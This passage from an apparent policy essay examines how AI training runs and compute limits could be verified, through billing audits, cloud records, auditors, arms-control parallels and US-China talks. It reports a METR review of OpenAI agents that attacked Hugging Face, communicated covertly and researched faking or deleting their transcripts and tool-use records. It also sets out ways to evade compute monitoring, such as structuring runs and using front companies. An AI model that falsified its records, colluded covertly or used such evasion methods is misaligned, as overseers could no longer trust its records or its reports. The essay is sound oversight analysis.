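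Records of customer usage are a good place to hide invented compute use because they contain so many small entries. A study of three schemes for auditing customers' bills showed how easily an AI company could exaggerate that usage. Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and the company charges for those tokens. In the most permissive case, a company could inflate the hidden usage by 1,469 per cent on average without detection. Even when customers could see all the reasoning, it could over-report usage by about 51 per cent, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

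The auditor could compare the logged tokens with customer payments. A company that padded its log to hide a training run would then have to show matching revenue or blame the gap on discounts and free users. This check would work better for paid services than for a free chatbot.

The company's management may not know that its logs are false. Dean and Larsen include conspiracies inside the company among the remaining risks, and AI agents now start many of the jobs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that studies AI risks, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents mistakenly believed that a test's scoring program would check how they had solved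 the test, so they did extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. They also developed ways to fake records of their tool use. Nobody has reported agents hiding a training run in this way, but the incident is a good reason to record chip use in a system that the jobs cannot write to.

METR's review also shows that an outsider can begin with incomplete records. OpenAI first invited the reviewers for two days. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The reviewers could notice the gaps partly because they were investigating a known event. An auditor looking for an unknown training run might not have that clue.

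### Work under the wrong label

If the log is complete but the company has labelled some capabilities work as safety research, the published sample of 30 projects would help reveal it. The company draws the sample in proportion to computing, so larger projects are more likely to be included. If a tenth of the computing in the category had the wrong label, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least some of it. If the share were 1 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent in one disclosure but 95 per cent over ten disclosures, which take about 20 weeks. The reader would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the company wrote.

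The August proposal avoids having to decide what counts as safety research. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing to it, perhaps 5 per cent at first and 25 later, and publish the code and results. A company could still do capabilities research under that label, but its competitors could use the published work without having to do it themselves.

Outsourcing is harder to deal with because a company could sell inference to a friendly firm, which uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. Every log entry would correctly record a paying customer. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors would also have to check those promises.

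A company could also manipulate its accounts through the rate it uses to convert between chips. Suppose it has equal numbers of old and new chips and does all its capabilities research on the new ones. That research takes 50 per cent of its computing if it counts both kinds equally, but 67 per cent if it counts each new chip as two old ones.

SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cap the share of their computing that the largest developers can use for frontier research and development, starting in April 2027. The bill does not yet set the percentage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they warn that each developer could choose whichever measurement method gives it the lowest share. Developers would also have to publish their compute allocations, but independent verification would not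 begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then.

### What cloud providers can record

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has a second set of records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes what providers can record, drawing on a 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues to use cloud companies as intermediaries in regulation.

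A provider necessarily knows how many machines a customer reserved, of what type and for how long. These records give a maximum for the computation the customer could have done, and the customer can't understate that maximum. Providers also monitor energy use, traffic between machines, and data entering and leaving the cluster. Some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are, the kind of data Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses. Providers keep customers' names, addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers for billing and security.

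Cloud providers do not normally collect the customer's code, data or training settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy. Heim and colleagues thought chips could eventually confirm facts about these without revealing them, but that building this into the hardware would take two to four years. For now, cloud records can show that a customer ran something large that looked like training, but not whether the data were forbidden.

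A recent US rule gives providers a stronger reason to know who their customers are. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). Chinese developers had been using NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

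The rule could produce useful records for an inspector, since a data centre has to know who is using its chips, and how much they use, to tell whether it needs a licence. But the requirement depends on the customer and the amount of computing, whatever the purpose, so a licensed customer could use the chips for training or inference. A developer from another country could also carry out a prohibited run that the rule doesn't cover.

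### Runs split among providers

A developer could split a training run into pieces that each stay below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer to avoid money-laundering checks. The pieces can run one after another, or at the same time on several accounts that exchange updates.

One proposed method first sorts each job by its total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job that exceeds the thresholds for all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, the suggested threshold for total operations is 10²⁴, because many small jobs may belong to one large run.

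The provider or regulator then gathers all of a customer's potential training jobs from every provider. It adds up the computation from jobs that ran in sequence, and from jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If a combination exceeds the legal limit, or computes fast enough to reach it within three or four years, an inspector investigates. Disguising a job, for instance as a weather simulation, does little to help the customer because adding other activity doesn't reduce the computation that training needs.

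This argument is theoretical and depends on several assumptions. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that all of them identify their customers, and that they share reports with one another or a central body. They consider this sharing mainly a political problem, because countries such as the United States and China would have to cooperate. They also assume that developers want their model within about 18 months. A developer willing to wait much longer could stay below the speed threshold, though by then better models would probably be available elsewhere.

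The method would be much less practical with a low limit. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, a customer needs about 2,600 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in three years, so the speed test would flag only customers with at least that many. With the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, it would flag anyone who rented 26 or more chips. Far more than ten companies can supply 26 chips, and most of their customers would be innocent.

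Identifying customers may be a bigger weakness than Seferis and Fist acknowledge. Their procedure groups jobs by customer, so if a developer rents through ten front companies, each with real staff and a real bank account, the provider sees ten customers. Banks have the same difficulty with money launderers, and a state could easily create such companies.

Seferis and Fist concede that the method fails if the pieces hardly need to exchange data. Experiments with small models, on only four sites with eight chips each, had already cut the traffic between sites by a factor of about 500. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model normally exchanges 70 gigabytes of updates every ten seconds. With 500 times less traffic, each site would send 70 gigabytes every 83 minutes, or about 22 terabytes during an 18-day run. A provider could notice that, especially at regular intervals, but a customer backing up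 a large video library may send as much. A developer could also train separate parts of a model independently and join them at the end, which would require almost no traffic until then.

When a company owns its data centres, no cloud provider holds a second set of records, so an outsider has to rely on an auditor.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The main plan for outside audits of American developers comes from the accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it also includes protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems.

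The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

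None of these commitments mentions training runs or computing power. The auditors might examine a company's compute account if the company asked them to, and the control standards might cover who can start a large run, but the commitments require neither. They also set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

### Independence and trade secrets

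Under the accord, the companies choose their own auditors. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason not to question a small gap in its compute account, and the earlier calculation showed that a small gap can be enough to hide a prohibited training run.

METR's review of OpenAI is one alternative. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, which METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates the review covered and could redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Those terms may be reasonable for investigating an incident with a company's cooperation. But an auditor looking for a prohibited run would have to choose the dates, because a company hiding a run would choose dates that exclude it.

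Professional firms also want this work. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) argues for a permanent third-party role in overseeing AI computing, and cites a framework at the Emirati AI company G42 that the firm helped design. The firm discloses this interest. The paper leaves open how to accredit such overseers, control their conflicts of interest, prevent a few firms from dominating the work, and decide who is liable when an audit fails.

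Giving auditors better access also exposes more secrets. A complete compute log contains the company's code, its datasets and some of its customers' messages, and a competitor could learn which ideas are working from the pattern of experiments alone. Companies will therefore want few auditors, working on company premises, with strict limits on what they can take away. The August proposal faces the same conflict over published safety research. If companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code out of that research and make it less useful, so the proposal would let auditors approve exceptions after seeing the full records.

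## The arms control record and expert estimates

No regulator can fine the United States or China for giving an auditor false records, as it could a company. The longest history of checks between rival states comes from nuclear weapons. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme is not supplying a weapons programme. Under arms control treaties, states check one another's weapons or tests, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance.

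### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and each visit would also be an opportunity to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither came from a technical expert.

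Suppose 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and one was a secret test. Three random visits would have a 6 per cent chance of reaching the right site, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If five of the 50 were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 28 per cent with three visits and 55 per cent with seven. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits could have ruled out a single secret test.

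The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. An AI agreement could similarly limit giant data centres that satellites can see and leave out small training runs.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, is a closer parallel to a FLOP limit because it capped the size of underground tests at 150 kilotons. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, but seismic estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The treaty did not come into force until 1990.

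### How much material, and how quickly

Panda describes the IAEA's core task as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The agency sets a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. Its traditional goal is to detect a loss of that size within a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if the uranium still needs enrichment.

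The same reasoning can be used to set a significant quantity for chips. At the speed used in the earlier examples, about 960 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's training limit, in 30 days. An inspector visiting monthly would have to notice 960 missing chips, and one visiting yearly would have to notice 80. The nuclear figure has stayed the same for decades, but the number of chips would have to fall as algorithms improved.

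Even plutonium is hard to account for exactly. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants therefore rely on cameras, seals and their own presence as well as the accounts. They would face the same difficulty with a company that cannot explain 0.9 per cent of its chip-hours, and would probably need similar measures.

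### What routine inspection missed in Iraq

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, where they checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

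The inspectors had checked the declared material correctly, but their coverage was too narrow, so more frequent visits to the same buildings would not have helped. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. They can also wipe surfaces and test the cloth for traces of uranium, which may remain long after the work has stopped.

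Inspectors looking for prohibited AI training runs would have no equivalent of that cloth. If an operator erased the disks after a hidden run, nothing left in the building would show what the chips had computed, and inspectors who arrived later would have to rely on records and witnesses.

### Where the comparison holds

Like enriched uranium, AI chips are scarce, come from a few very specialised factories, and are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that, for AI development that needs thousands of these chips, the foreseeable difficulties could fall to levels that nuclear arms control has managed successfully. To prepare, researchers would have to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete system whose gaps they could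 close quickly once they had the political will.

The comparison with nuclear arms control fails for software. Removing uranium from a plant leaves less of it there, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Permitted and prohibited work also use the same chips. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a chip running a model for customers can be switched to training as soon as someone loads a different program. Counting chips therefore does much less to limit training than counting warheads does to limit an arsenal.

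Daley adds a strategic difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were about equally strong and vulnerable. If a lead in AI might give one country a lasting monopoly, that country has little reason to accept monitoring.

He also argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. The access that reassures a rival may also reveal secrets, and restricting that access leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them work out secrets from what they are allowed to see. Domestic opponents of a deal can use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

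### How soon the methods could be ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of dozens of methods. "High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means the method is politically intractable or a very difficult technical project. The time estimates cover both design and installation.

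| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Comparing chip readings with witnessed recordings | High | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | 2–4 years |
| Inspectors reading code | Medium | 1–2 years |
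| Re-running parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Sealed monitoring processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Software that blocks the backward pass | Low | 2–15 years |

These estimates are the judgements of two researchers, Scher and Thiergart, from November 2024. They call the estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and describe their assumptions as very optimistic.

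The estimated times are counted from the start of such an effort, and no government has begun one. The estimate for comparing readings with witnessed recordings was under two years. Two years later, Kimpson had tested the idea on only one chip with one small model. This limited progress is better evidence of a lack of effort than of a wrong estimate.

The estimates suggest that counting chips and limiting their connections would be fairly quick, while finding out what the chips computed would take longer. Some methods also depend on others. For example, re-running a rival's training requires a data centre that both sides trust, so the estimate of up to six years for the data centre may matter more than the five-year estimate for re-running.

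Scher and Thiergart are nevertheless hopeful, because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also describes some schemes as workable. One would combine special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that protects each side's secrets. According to the report, detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons are less promising, because such rules face severe political obstacles.

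### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose combining methods into six layers of verification. Each complete layer could check declared work and search for undeclared work on its own, so the system would still function if one failed. Each layer therefore has to do more than a slice in the Swiss-cheese comparison, where the slices depend on one another.

The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and outside sensors combined with checks such as replay. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement.

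The benefit of multiple layers depends on how independent they are. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it 1.6 per cent of the time. Losing one would raise that only to 3.1 per cent. But if there were also a 10 per cent chance that a single trick defeated every layer, the miss rate could not fall below 10 per cent, however many layers the inspectors added.

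Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but some share weaknesses. The taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record. If only a few loyal people know about a violation, whistleblowing and interviews are both likely to fail.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one among six would be 26 per cent. Inspectors could wait until two layers agreed, which would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 3 per cent and still catch 89 per cent of violations in the 50 per cent example.

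The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. They need little new technology and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They expect that a state could circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. For now, a government would have to rely mainly on the people-based layers, even though their effectiveness is the hardest to estimate.

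### The United States and China

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) is a rare joint paper on the subject by American, Chinese and other authors. It discusses how to turn an AI governance goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, then describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

Shih and colleagues also consider how to develop verification methods that both countries would trust, which was the purpose of the shared test measurements in 1988. They say that some methods are more mature than others and that finding acceptable arrangements will take further research, testing, and work with governments and industry. The paper is evidence that researchers from both countries can discuss verification in common terms, but it does not commit either government.

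Official talks have been much less specific. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the AI discussions among the most important results of the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the US calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

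The United States and China were still developing the incident channel on 12 November and planned to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). None of these plans commits either country to inspections or a limit on training.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Daley examines a modest agreement that might come first. Each country would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but the agreement would not cap training. A jointly run office would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. This would appeal to governments that mainly want to avoid surprises.

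### Verify a halt or verify limits

Governments that want to slow AI development could stop training or only restrict it, and each option would require a different kind of verification. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes the two. Inference-only verification checks that monitored chips only run permitted models, which could support a global pause on training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. It is arguably harder, but it allows some training to continue.

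A halt is easier to check because any training is a violation, so inspectors do not have to measure the size of a run or judge its purpose. Governments could also use crude obstacles that would be unacceptable if training were still legal. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, or re-running outputs strictly enough to leave almost no room for hidden data. It argues that one such measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that finding a way around it would take at least a year. Since installation might also take about a year, governments would have two years to develop something better.

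That estimate assumes that AI does not rapidly speed up the search for new algorithms, one of the developments a halt would be meant to prevent. The obstacles are not ready either. Amodo estimated that wiping part of a modern rack, even without disks, would take 43 minutes, so wiping every few minutes would require a much faster method.

Supporters of a halt also think limits would gain too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development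 as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees. In a passage Lifland quotes, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. A halt would also hurt companies far more than a limit. In the AI Futures Project's example account, 64 per cent of a company's computing goes to capabilities research and about 20 per cent to customers. Much of that research involves training, so companies would have to find other uses for many of their chips. A strict halt would also stop training meant to make models safer.

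The most confident case for limits relies on human inspectors instead of new devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the other country's AI companies. They would be able to read internal messages, code, work logs and chip records, question employees, and inspect the hardware. With that access, they could check detailed rules on method that outside sensors can hardly check, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research unaided or a limit on which abilities a company may improve.

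The inspectors would learn the companies' secrets. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, because states can already steal most of them through spies and cyberattacks. That underestimates the harm, since inspectors who had read a company's code could take its best algorithms home to a secret project. The comparison with Soviet and American inspectors counting warheads is also weaker than it seems, because an operator can fake a work log more easily than a missile. Still, this is the only proposal for checking detailed limits that could start without years of engineering, if both governments accepted the loss of secrecy.

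On 1 December, Lui warned against staking all or most technical and political effort on inference-only verification. Lui does not call the approach useless or propose rushing into training verification instead.

There are good reasons for that caution. Inference-only tools are useful mainly if governments agree to a halt, and neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed one. If they agreed on a limit instead, inspectors would have spent years preparing to enforce a different rule. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference. Even a halt needs a way to approve updates to the permitted models, or companies could not correct a dangerous fault.

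The two sides disagree mainly about what to fund now, and less about the eventual order. AI 2040, a scenario Lui cites as an example of the inference-first approach, would introduce verified training later. But if training verification takes five years to develop and work on it starts only once a halt is in place, the halt would have to last at least five years or end before anyone could check the training that followed.

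### After a violation is found

In his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detecting a violation deters nobody unless the violator also fears the response. Governments may find the evidence ambiguous, or decide that the drawbacks of acting on it are too great.

In North Korea, for example, IAEA inspectors found in 1992 that plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration. They asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In 1993, the agency reported the matter to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme from 1994 to 2002, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

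The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Panda cites as an example of extremely intrusive verification, ended in a similar failure. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew five years later, and the treaty's limits on Russia ended too. An operator with 10,000 chips could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days, so a response that slow would come long after the run finished.

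Evidence about AI may be even easier to dispute. A plutonium sample has a definite composition, but an unexplained 1 per cent of chip-hours could come from a software fault or a secret run. Officials who want to preserve an agreement have reason to believe the innocent explanation, and opponents have reason to reject it. In Daley's example, the parties would therefore decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what would follow. They would then have less to argue about during a crisis, although a government could still refuse to carry out the consequences.

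AI Frontiers argues that either country could also act alone, by cutting off chip supplies or sabotaging the other's training runs. Export controls can take months to have much effect on an operator that already owns its chips. Sabotage could start the kind of conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.

The consequence of a violation could also be automatic. Scher and Thiergart describe operating licences that let a chip run for a fixed time or number of operations, after which a regulator or the other country must renew them. A violator's chips would then stop unless someone renewed their licences, so political hesitation would no longer help the violator. Scher and Thiergart estimate that implementing this on existing chips would take one to three years, but think it very unlikely that the licences alone would withstand a state's attempts to break them. A country could also withhold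 renewal to damage a rival that had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used to punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use.
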